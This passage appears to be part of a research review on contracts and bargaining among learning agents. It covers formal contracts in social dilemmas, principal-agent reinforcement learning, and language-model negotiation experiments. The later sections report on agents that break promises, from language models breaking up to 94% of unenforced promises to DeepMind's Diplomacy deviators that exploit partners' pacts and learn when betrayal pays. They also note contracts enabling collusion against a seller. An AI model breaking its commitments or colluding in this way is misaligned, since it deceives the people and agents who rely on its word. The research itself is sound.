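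Their theorem covers Markov games in which everyone can observe the full state and all actions. If the proposer can choose from a rich enough set of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximises the agents' total reward. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the agents' strategies form a Nash equilibrium from every point in the game onwards, which rules out empty threats.

The example of the two robots shows why this holds. If B refuses a contract, both defect and B gets 1. A can propose that both cooperate, that B pays A 1, and that a robot that defects pays the other a fine of 3 instead. Under this contract, cooperating is best for each robot whatever the other does, so A gets 3 and B gets 1. B would also get 1 by refusing, so a tiny extra payment is enough to make it accept.

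If the agents were in an equilibrium with a total below the maximum of 4, A could propose the efficient plan, give B slightly more than B would get by refusing, and keep the rest. A would gain by doing this, so the inefficient outcome can't have been an equilibrium. With more agents and more steps, the contract specifies the best joint plan and sets each fine higher than anything an agent could gain by departing from the plan.

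The proof does not establish whether learners will find such a contract. An agent that signs one before it knows how to behave under it may do badly and learn to refuse all contracts. Christoffersen and colleagues address this with a training method called MOCA, in which agents first practise under many different contracts and only then learn which ones to propose and accept.

The experiments included simple payoff tables and longer games about traffic, pollution and a shared resource, with groups of two, four and eight agents. Contracts generally led to higher total reward than separate training without payments, and did better than gifting.

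Gifting lets an agent hand reward to another without conditions. *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (2026) describes one version in which the giver loses what it gives and another in which it draws on a fixed budget for each episode. Gifts can help when agents avoid cooperation because it's risky. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021) uses the example of a hunt that yields more food than foraging but goes badly for an agent that hunts alone. A gift makes up for some of that risk. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, the recipient keeps a gift whether or not it cooperates, so its best choice is still to defect.

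Agents can also learn a function that rewards others for particular behaviour. In LIO, a well-known method of this kind, the incentive doesn't come out of the giver's own reward, according to *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024). Such an incentive can change behaviour, but it adds new reward instead of transferring it between agents.

Many methods of this kind use incentives of a fixed size. If all the rewards in the robots' table were ten times larger, defecting would gain 10, and a promise of 1.5 would be too small to deter it. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) propose a method called DRIVE in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*. Agents using DRIVE exchange differences in reward, so the incentives scale with the rewards. Altmann and colleagues report that this kept agents cooperating in games where the rewards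 changed and earlier methods failed.

### How much a contract can say

If contracts can depend on every state and every combination of actions, there are far too many possible contracts to search, so Christoffersen and colleagues designed a small family of contracts by hand for each game. In the pollution game, the other agents jointly pay an agent for each piece of waste it removes, and the agents only have to agree on the amount. The designers had already solved much of the problem by working out which behaviour deserves payment.

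In the journal version, *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues (2024) attribute this to search rather than incentives. They prove that a richer set of contracts leads to higher total reward, even when agents see only part of the state. The designer therefore has to weigh what the contracts can achieve against how hard it is to find good ones.

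In *Algorithmic Contract Design with Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Molina Concha, Park and colleagues (2026) automate part of this search. In their version of the pollution game, five harvesters are already present and an outside planner, the principal, can recruit up to five cleaners. The contract sets the number of cleaners to recruit and a tax on the harvesters that pays them. Evaluating a contract requires training all the agents under it, so a statistical model predicts which contracts are worth trying. Each search tried only 20.

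The best contract recruited all five cleaners at a tax rate of 0.04. The harvesters' average return was 50.0, up from 30.3 in a game with no recruits, while each cleaner got 0.28, just above the required minimum of 0. Part of the harvesters' gain comes from having five more workers rather than from the terms of the contract. The principal searched over only two numbers, but each candidate contract required a complete training run.

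### When nobody can see what an agent did

The robots' contract pays for cooperation, so someone has to observe whether B cooperated. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024) drops this requirement. A principal sees only the outcome of an agent's action and bases the payment on that outcome. Payments can't be negative, so the principal can't fine an agent, and the agent needs no money of its own.

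One of their examples has an agent that can make an effort at a cost of 0.8. With effort, a good outcome has a probability of 0.9, and without effort only 0.1. The good outcome is worth about 1.56 to the principal. Taking one such decision by itself, if the principal pays b for a good outcome, the agent makes the effort when

0.9b − 0.8 ≥ 0.1b

which means that b must be at least 1. The principal then earns 0.9 × (1.56 − 1) ≈ 0.5 on average, compared with 0.16 without a contract. If it could see the effort, it would pay just 0.8 and keep 0.6. The missing 0.1 goes to the agent, because a payment for good outcomes also rewards luck.

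Ivanov and colleagues extend this to long tasks in which the principal and the agent both learn. They prove that alternately finding each one's best response to the other reaches a subgame-perfect equilibrium when the principal knows how the task works. They then test a version learned with neural networks on two agents that collect coins on a 7 × 7 grid. Each agent values coins of its own colour five times as much as coins of the other colour, so the group does best if each leaves the other's coins alone. The principal learns when to pay. A simpler handwritten payment rule, inspired by formal contracts, achieves a significantly lower total with the same amount of money.

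This principal brings its own money, whereas the agents in Christoffersen and colleagues' games only move reward among themselves. It also trained with access to the agents' learning problem before facing agents that it couldn't inspect. Hidden actions make the contracts more complicated. *Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2024) shows that if the agent plans ahead, the best payments must depend on what happened earlier as well as on the current state. *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (2025) adds agents whose types are hidden and who can reject a contract.

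### Promises with and without enforcement

Language models can write contracts without a template, which makes the set of possible contracts much larger. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, tested this with six models in a two-player board game. Each player crosses a 4 × 4 board and gives up a chip of the matching colour for every square. One starts with red chips and the other with blue ones, so they often need each other's help. Reaching the goal earns 20 points, and every chip left over earns 5.

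The players could promise to pay for each other's later moves, but nothing forced them to keep these promises. On average they broke 32% of them, ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for the small model Qwen-3-30B.

In another condition, the players first negotiated which squares each would supply chips for. A separate model turned the agreement into structured data, both players approved it, and the program then moved the chips automatically. A player that couldn't deliver a promised chip scored 0. These contracts raised the total score from 77% to 89% of the maximum.

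A third version used the conversation itself as the contract, and the separate model decided before each move whether the agreement covered that move. The table shows how often both players reached the goal on boards where each needed two chips from the other.

| Agreement | Both reached the goal |
|---|---|
| Promises only | 61% |
| Contract that the program executes | 79% |
| Contract in ordinary language | 46% |

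The ordinary-language contracts covered about as many squares as the others, roughly 1.3 per player, which was not quite enough. Players with executable contracts made up the difference through further trades. Players with ordinary-language contracts made only half as many further trades, often because they believed the contract already covered everything. Enforcement therefore didn't help players who misjudged what their contract covered.

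Wyse and colleagues ran most models only once per board and always paired a model with a copy of itself. The models also didn't learn during the experiment, so the results show whether they can already write useful contracts but not whether independent learners would discover them.

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) mixed six different models in four social dilemmas and told each to maximise its own points. In the contract version, every player proposed a contract, all voted on the proposals, and the winning one took effect if everybody accepted it. The scale in the table runs from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates).

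| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.07 |
| Reputation (new partners who can see past behaviour) | 0.23–0.32 |
| Repeated play with the same partners | 0.59 |
| A mediator that acts for those who delegate to it | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.80 |

Tewolde and colleagues then simulated a population in which the more successful models became more common. Scores rose to at least 0.99 under each of contracts, mediation and repeated play, but fell to 0.02 without any of them. Since selection for selfish success supported cooperation under these arrangements, the contracts don't seem to depend on the models being kind.

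Contracts still have bad equilibria in this setting. If every other player is going to refuse and defect, one player can't do better by accepting. Christoffersen and colleagues' theorem rules out such outcomes, but for a different procedure from the one Tewolde and colleagues use, which has several proposals and a vote. Weaker models also had trouble with the contracts. GPT-4o averaged only 0.45 with them. Even in a hunting game where the players only needed to coordinate, contracts didn't solve the problem for GPT-4o or the small Qwen model.

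### Who keeps the gain

In the robots' contract, the proposer gets 3 and the other robot 1, although both do the same work. Under the theorem, contracts maximise the total, but the proposer has no reason to share it. Tewolde and colleagues point out that designs which guarantee an efficient result can divide it very unequally. In their experiment, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.14 under contracts, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.56, and Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes "overly nice".

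The form of the contract also matters. Wyse and colleagues let players negotiate over either squares or points. On boards where only one player needed help, 49% of the contracts over squares gave both players the same number of squares. Negotiating over squares on these boards raised the weaker player's average score by 68%, but the stronger player gained nothing significant and so had little reason to sign. When players traded points instead, 39% of the contracts gave points to only one player.

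Christoffersen and colleagues' guarantee can fail when two agents propose payments, so letting everyone propose them is not a sure remedy. Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, illustrate this with two drivers heading towards each other. If only driver 1 swerves, driver 1 gets 1 and driver 2 gets 2. If only driver 2 swerves, driver 1 gets 2 and driver 2 gets 0. If both go straight, each gets −10.

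A side payment can serve as a threat. Driver 1 now promises to pay 20 to driver 2 if driver 1 swerves while driver 2 goes straight. Swerving would then leave driver 1 with −19, which is worse than crashing. Driver 2 knows that driver 1 will go straight, so driver 2 has to swerve. Driver 1 gets 2 instead of 1 and never pays the 20, but the total falls from 3 to 2.

Geffner and colleagues prevent this by limiting how much each player can promise per round. After each round, the talks continue only if everyone agrees. Suppose two players get 0 each if both choose X, 10 and −3 if both choose Y, and −2 each if they choose differently. In each of six rounds, player 1 promises to pay player 2 one more unit if both choose Y, which changes their payoffs for that outcome from 10 and −3 to 4 and 3. If either player departs from this plan, the talks end and both choose X. A promise of 1 is too small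 to make either player switch to Y alone, because doing so loses 2.

Geffner and colleagues prove that, apart from some special cases, this procedure can support any division of the maximum total payoff that leaves every player better off than in the original equilibrium. The result permits a fair division but doesn't select one. They suggest agreeing on a default, such as an equal split of the gain. Bargaining theory offers other options, including the Nash bargaining solution. Geffner and colleagues also concede that players may not reach a good equilibrium even when one exists.

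Even a contract that is fair to its signatories can harm others. In Banchio and Skrzypacz's first-price auction, the two bidders could agree to bid 0.05 each, with a fine of 0.5 for bidding more. Each would then earn 0.475 on average, while outbidding the other would bring at most 0.40 after the fine. The contract would stabilize the low prices that the Q-learners reached by accident. If the seller isn't a party to the contract, this outcome is socially optimal under the theorem's definition, which adds up only the bidders' rewards. Tewolde and colleagues warn that the arrangements in their study could support this kind of collusion.

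## Bargaining over joint plans, from two-party offers to Diplomacy

Most of the contracts in the last section moved reward from one agent to another. Agents that can't transfer reward can still bargain over a joint plan. For example, two allies in a war game might bargain over which province to attack. Each plan determines both how much they gain together and how that gain is split, so they may disagree about which plan is best.

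### Choosing among agreements

What the agents get if they don't agree is called the disagreement point. The Nash bargaining solution, proposed by the mathematician John Nash in 1950, is the agreement that maximises

(s₁ − d₁) × (s₂ − d₂)

where s₁ and s₂ are the two agents' payoffs under the agreement and d₁ and d₂ are their payoffs at the disagreement point. Agreements that leave either agent worse off than disagreement don't count.

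Suppose two delivery robots can follow one of three joint plans. Without an agreement, A gets 2 and B gets 1.

| Plan | A gets | B gets | Gains over disagreement | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 2 | 8 and 1 | 8 |
| Y | 6 | 5 | 4 and 4 | 16 |
| Z | 3 | 8 | 1 and 7 | 7 |

The Nash solution is Y. X has the larger total, but without payments it gives almost the whole gain to A. If the robots could pay each other, they would do better to carry out X and have A pay B 3.5, leaving A with 6.5 and B with 5.5.

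If A finds other work that pays 5, its payoff at the disagreement point rises from 2 to 5, and it would refuse Z. The gains are then 5 and 1 under X, and 1 and 4 under Y, so the solution switches to X. A has a stronger position because it needs the agreement less.

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Bargaining under Risk and Asymmetric Information* (Schmid, Belzner and colleagues, 2020) lists the four conditions from which Nash derived the formula. No other agreement may be better for both agents than the chosen one. If both agents are in the same situation, they must get the same payoff. Removing an agreement that was not chosen, such as Z in the table, must not change the result. The units in which an agent measures its payoffs must not matter either. If B's payoffs were all ten times larger, every product would be ten times larger and Y would still have the largest, but the plan with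 the highest total would change from X to Z.

### Alternating offers

Nash's formula gives an outcome but doesn't describe how agents reach it. In the alternating offers protocol, one agent makes an offer, and the other accepts it, makes a counter-offer or walks away. *Learning in automated negotiation* (Renting, 2025), a doctoral thesis on programs that bargain, uses a version with a deadline. If the agents reach no deal, each gets its reservation value, or nothing if it has none.

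The economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed this protocol in 1982 for two agents dividing a pie that shrinks with every round. Suppose each refusal reduces the pie to 90% of its previous size. If only one round is allowed, the first agent can demand practically everything, because the other gets nothing by refusing. With two rounds, the second agent makes the last offer and could keep the remaining 0.9, so the first agent has to offer 0.9 at once and keeps 0.1. With three rounds, the first agent makes the last offer and gets 0.91.

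These swings get smaller as the number of rounds grows. Without a deadline, let x be the share that an agent gets when it is making the offer. It must give the other agent as much as that agent would get by refusing and making the next offer, so

1 − x = 0.9x

and x is about 0.53. The first agent gets 53% and the other 47%, and they agree immediately. The less the pie shrinks per round, the closer this comes to an equal split, which is the Nash solution here.

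The calculation requires each agent to know what the other wants and to trust it to make the same calculation. Programs in practical negotiations usually know only their own preferences, so their designers have often used simple rules for conceding. Chang (2020), in *Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gives a common one (this is a different Chang from the author of the work on module societies). At time t, with a deadline at T, the agent demands a payoff of at least

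P_min + (P_max − P_min) × [1 − (t/T)^(1/c)]

where c controls how fast it concedes. If an agent's demands run from 1 down to 0.4, then halfway to the deadline it still demands 0.98 with c = 0.2, but only 0.70 with c = 1 and 0.48 with c = 5. Researchers call the stubborn kind "Boulware" and the soft kind "Conceder". Other agents use a form of tit-for-tat, matching the size of their concessions to the opponent's.

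### Two learners divide a grid

Schmid and colleagues gave two independent Q-learners a bargaining problem without offers. The agents move around a grid and claim every cell they step on. Each agent's payoff is the fraction of the grid it has claimed by the end. If an agent steps on a cell the other has already claimed, bargaining fails and both get −1.

The agents differed in their attitude to risk. They learned how likely each possible return was, and chose the action with the best average return over only the worst cases, a certain fraction of all cases. The smaller this fraction, the more cautious the agent. After 120,000 episodes, more cautious agents tended to get smaller shares and their opponents larger ones, as bargaining theory predicts for people who dislike risk. On the grid, a move towards disputed cells may bring −1, so a cautious agent stays away and leaves them to its opponent.

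In a second experiment, a seller set the lowest price it would accept and a buyer set the highest price it would pay. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the buyer's price. Only the seller could see whether the item was of low or high quality. A low-quality item was worth 0.1 to the seller and 0.3 to the buyer, and a high-quality one was worth 0.4 and 0.6, so every trade could benefit both.

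The agents failed to agree most often when the two qualities were about equally common. Schmid and colleagues explain that a buyer who can't see the quality offers only what a low-quality item justifies, so the seller keeps the good ones. A short calculation supports this. Suppose half the items are good and the seller accepts any price that covers the item's worth to it. A buyer that offers 0.4 gets every item and gains 0.45 − 0.4 = 0.05 on average. A buyer that offers 0.1 gets only the bad items but gains 0.2 on each, or 0.10 on average across all items. The low offer is therefore better for the buyer, even though half the possible trades fail. The high offer becomes better once more than 60% of the items are good. In the experiment, agreement was also more common when the buyer valued good items more highly, especially if most items were good.

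Some of these failures are therefore deliberate. The buyer gives up some trades because the remaining ones are more profitable, and more training wouldn't change that.

### Holding out or giving in

Chang trained two neural networks together, one to make offers and one to decide when to accept. Against opponents that concede over time, the networks learned to wait for good offers. Against some tit-for-tat opponents, they obtained fairer deals by making threats that would have left them worse off if carried out. In classical game theory, such threats are empty because a rational agent would back down. But a learner can still acquire the habit of refusing unfair offers, and the threat works if its opponent adapts to that habit.

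In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Concurrent Bilateral Negotiation*, Bagga, Paoletti and colleagues (2020) trained a buyer to negotiate with several sellers of a second-hand laptop at once. This improves the buyer's disagreement point in each negotiation, since it can still buy from another seller. One network decides whether to accept, counter or leave, and another sets the price of any counter-offer. The buyer first learned to imitate two handwritten strategies, then improved by trial and error until it did better than both. A buyer trained against one type of seller also adapted quickly to others. The sellers followed fixed strategies, so the buyer never faced an opponent that was also learning.

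Renting's thesis covers deals with several issues, such as the price, number and delivery date of computer chips. Agents rate each option on each issue, and an agent's utility is typically a weighted sum of these ratings, scaled from 0 to 1. The first method started from a handwritten strategy with adjustable settings. A search program tried different settings against many opponents and chose those that worked best. Renting then entered the agent in a tournament against 16 opponents it hadn't trained against, on new negotiation problems. The table shows some of the results, and its averages include failed talks.

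| Agent | Own utility | Opponent's utility | Talks that ended in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardliner, which never concedes | 0.496 | 0.240 | 50% |
| Conceder | 0.577 | 0.848 | 96% |
| Boulware | 0.662 | 0.786 | 97% |
| SimpleAgent, the runner-up | 0.756 | 0.437 | 80% |
| Renting's agent | 0.795 | 0.566 | 92% |

The Hardliner reaches a deal in half of its negotiations, getting nearly everything in those and nothing in the rest. The Conceder nearly always reaches a deal, but mostly on its opponent's terms. Renting's agent held out long enough to get good deals and still reached agreement more often than the runner-up.

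The second method built a small portfolio of strategies and learned to choose among them using features of the problem and of the opponent's past behaviour. Against a new opponent, the agent used its best all-round strategy until it had enough data to choose. In a second tournament, again with unfamiliar opponents, this agent reached 0.788, compared with 0.752 for the runner-up and 0.742 for the best all-round strategy used alone. Switching from that single strategy to the portfolio also raised the opponents' average utility from 0.560 to 0.627, so the agent must have found deals that were better for both sides or reached agreement more often.

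Both methods depend on strategies that people designed. For the third method, Renting trained a neural network from scratch with PPO. An ordinary network needs a fixed number of inputs and outputs, but negotiations differ in how many issues and options they have. Renting represented each issue and each option as a node in a graph and processed all the options with the same small set of weights, so one network could handle any number of them. After two million training steps against four simple opponents, the network did well on randomly generated problems that it had not been trained on.

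The policy carried over to new issues, but when Renting added agents from a 2022 competition to the training and test opponents, the network did much worse, even against the four it had previously handled well. Its input contained only the latest offers and how often each option had come up, which probably made it hard to tell opponents apart. Many competition agents also hold out until just before the deadline, so a learner has to make a long series of apparently pointless offers before it discovers that holding out can work.

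### Seven players and their pacts

If two-party talks fail, the disagreement point is simply no deal. With more players, an agent that can't agree with one player can turn to another, and the two may then join forces against the player left out. This happens routinely in Diplomacy, a board game for seven players on an old map of Europe. In the standard game, players negotiate before every turn and then reveal their moves at the same time. In *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, Bachrach and Kramár (2022) describe how they and colleagues at DeepMind taught agents to negotiate in it. The study was published in *Nature Communications*.

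In Diplomacy, players need each other because units of equal strength block one another. If Red moves an army from Burgundy to Paris and Blue moves one there from Gascony, neither gets in. If a third army, in Picardy, supports Red's move, Red takes Paris. That army may belong to an ally, so two players who coordinate can take provinces that neither could take alone.

In the DeepMind study, a pact is a contract that restricts each signatory's next moves. It might forbid Red to move from the Ruhr to Burgundy and require Red to move from Piedmont to Marseilles, while placing similar restrictions on Green. The agents exchange these contracts in a fixed format rather than ordinary language. The researchers tested two sets of rules for reaching agreement, the Mutual Proposal Protocol and the Propose-Choose Protocol.

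The number of possible pacts grows extremely fast with the number of players. Seven players can form 21 pairs, and 120 groups of two or more. If each player has three units with ten possible orders each, one player has 1,000 possible plans, two have a million joint plans, three have a billion, and all seven have 10²¹. Contracts that only rule out certain moves add many more possibilities. Bargaining in pairs avoids the largest numbers, but even a pair has far too many joint plans to examine each one carefully.

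### What a pact is worth

DeepMind's team began with agents that already knew how to play Diplomacy without talking. Such an agent has a learned policy, which suggests likely moves for each player, and learned value estimates, which judge how well each player is doing in a given position. To evaluate a pact between Red and Green, an agent can use them as follows:

1. It draws moves for all seven players from the policy, keeping only moves by Red and Green that the pact allows.
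2. It works out the resulting position from the rules of the game and estimates its value for Red and for Green.
3. It repeats this many times and averages the values, because the other players' moves are uncertain.
4. It does the same without the pact, which gives the disagreement point.

The agent then chooses among the pacts using the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the players' gains. Suppose Red and Green each have a 14% chance of winning without a pact. One pact would raise their chances to 20% and 15%, and another would raise both to 17%. The products are 6 × 1 = 6 and 3 × 3 = 9, so the agent prefers the second pact, although the first has the larger total gain. This makes sense in a game without payments, since Green, who could look for a better partner, has little reason to sign a pact that mostly helps Red.

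The simulation covers only the next turn, and the agent relies on value estimates for everything after that. If those estimates are wrong for a type of position, the agent will misjudge every pact that leads to it. The disagreement point is also less certain than in a two-party game, because it depends on which pacts the other players make in the meantime.

Agents that negotiate in this way and always keep their word, called Baseline Negotiators, won significantly more often than agents that couldn't communicate, under both protocols. If we ignore draws, only one player can win, so a pact that raises Red and Green's combined chance of winning by 6 percentage points must lower the other players' combined chance by the same amount. The Nash solution is fair to the two players that sign the pact, but it doesn't account for the effect on the other five.

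### Breaking a pact

Promises in Diplomacy are not enforceable, unlike most of the contracts in the last section, so DeepMind's team built agents that sign pacts and then break them. A Simple Deviator plays as if it had never signed. A Conditional Deviator assumes that its partners will keep their promises and chooses its best moves accordingly. If Green has promised to send its army west, for example, a Conditional Deviator can attack the province that the army is about to leave.

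The table shows how the six kinds of negotiating agents treat pacts and how well they performed. The researchers measured performance by the ratio of the two sides' win rates.

| Agent | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline Negotiator | Keeps every pact | Significantly better than agents that can't talk |
| Simple Deviator | Ignores its pacts | Significantly better than Baseline Negotiators |
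| Conditional Deviator | Exploits its partners' promises | Overwhelmingly better than Baseline Negotiators |
| Binary Negotiator | Stops talking to any player that breaks a pact with it | Reduces the Conditional Deviators' advantage |
| Sanctioning Agent | Tries to harm any player that breaks a pact with it | Reduces that advantage much further |
| Learned Deviator | Learns when breaking a pact pays | Slightly better than Sanctioning Agents |

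Of the two simplest deviators, the Simple Deviator gains only the freedom to make any move it likes. The Conditional Deviator also uses the pact to predict what its partner will do, because an honest agent reveals information about its plans every time it signs. This information turned out to be worth much more than the freedom to move, so it accounts for most of the danger.

### Shunning and punishing

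A Binary Negotiator responds to a broken pact by refusing further deals with the deviator. Bachrach and Kramár call this reaction mild. The deviator loses one partner for future pacts, but it keeps what it has won and can still negotiate with players it hasn't betrayed.

A Sanctioning Agent tries only to improve its own position until another agent breaks a pact with it. It then also tries to worsen the deviator's position, so the deviator can lose more than the benefits of cooperation.

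The simple deviators can't respond to this, because they break pacts whatever the consequences. But the Learned Deviator plays many games against Sanctioning Agents and learns to break a pact only if the immediate gain is large enough and the victim is too weak to retaliate effectively. For example, it would keep a pact early in a game if breaking it would raise its chance of winning by 3 percentage points but retaliation would lower that chance by 10. Near the end, it would break a pact if doing so added 8 points and a victim with one army left could take back only 2.

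In the experiments, Learned Deviators kept more than 99.7% of their contracts and gained a slight advantage by occasionally breaking one late in the game. This figure shows that punishment works on an agent that cares only about winning, but it understates the remaining risk, because the agent breaks the contracts it gains most from breaking. A Learned Deviator that signed 100 contracts per game would betray someone in up to about one game in three, probably at a decisive moment.

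### Who learned what

The agents in this system learned to play the game and judge positions, but they bargain mostly by fixed rules. They simulate pacts and choose among them by a set procedure. Simple and Conditional Deviators are programmed to break pacts, and the two defensive types follow fixed rules about when to shun or punish. Only the Learned Deviator adjusts its treatment of pacts from experience, and its opponents' rules stay the same while it does.

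The threat of punishment is effective partly because the Sanctioning Agent can't reconsider it. Attacking a deviator uses moves that could have improved the agent's own position, and if several players want the deviator weakened, each would prefer that another player attack it. An agent free to learn might therefore stop punishing, and deviators might then learn that breaking pacts is safe again. The learning agent might also start breaking pacts itself.

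Bachrach and Kramár report that the team examined both possibilities, and that both can gradually erode cooperation. They suggest that agents may need to play several games with each other, or to keep their reputations from one game to the next. Either would give a betrayal in the final turns, when the victim has little time left to respond, consequences in later games. In Tewolde and colleagues' experiments with language models, repeated play was more effective than reputation.

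Diplomacy also makes betrayal easy to detect, because all players reveal their moves every turn. Bachrach and Kramár leave open how to combine negotiation with imperfect information. If agents could see only the results of each other's actions, a Sanctioning Agent would sometimes attack a partner that had kept its promise but had been unlucky.
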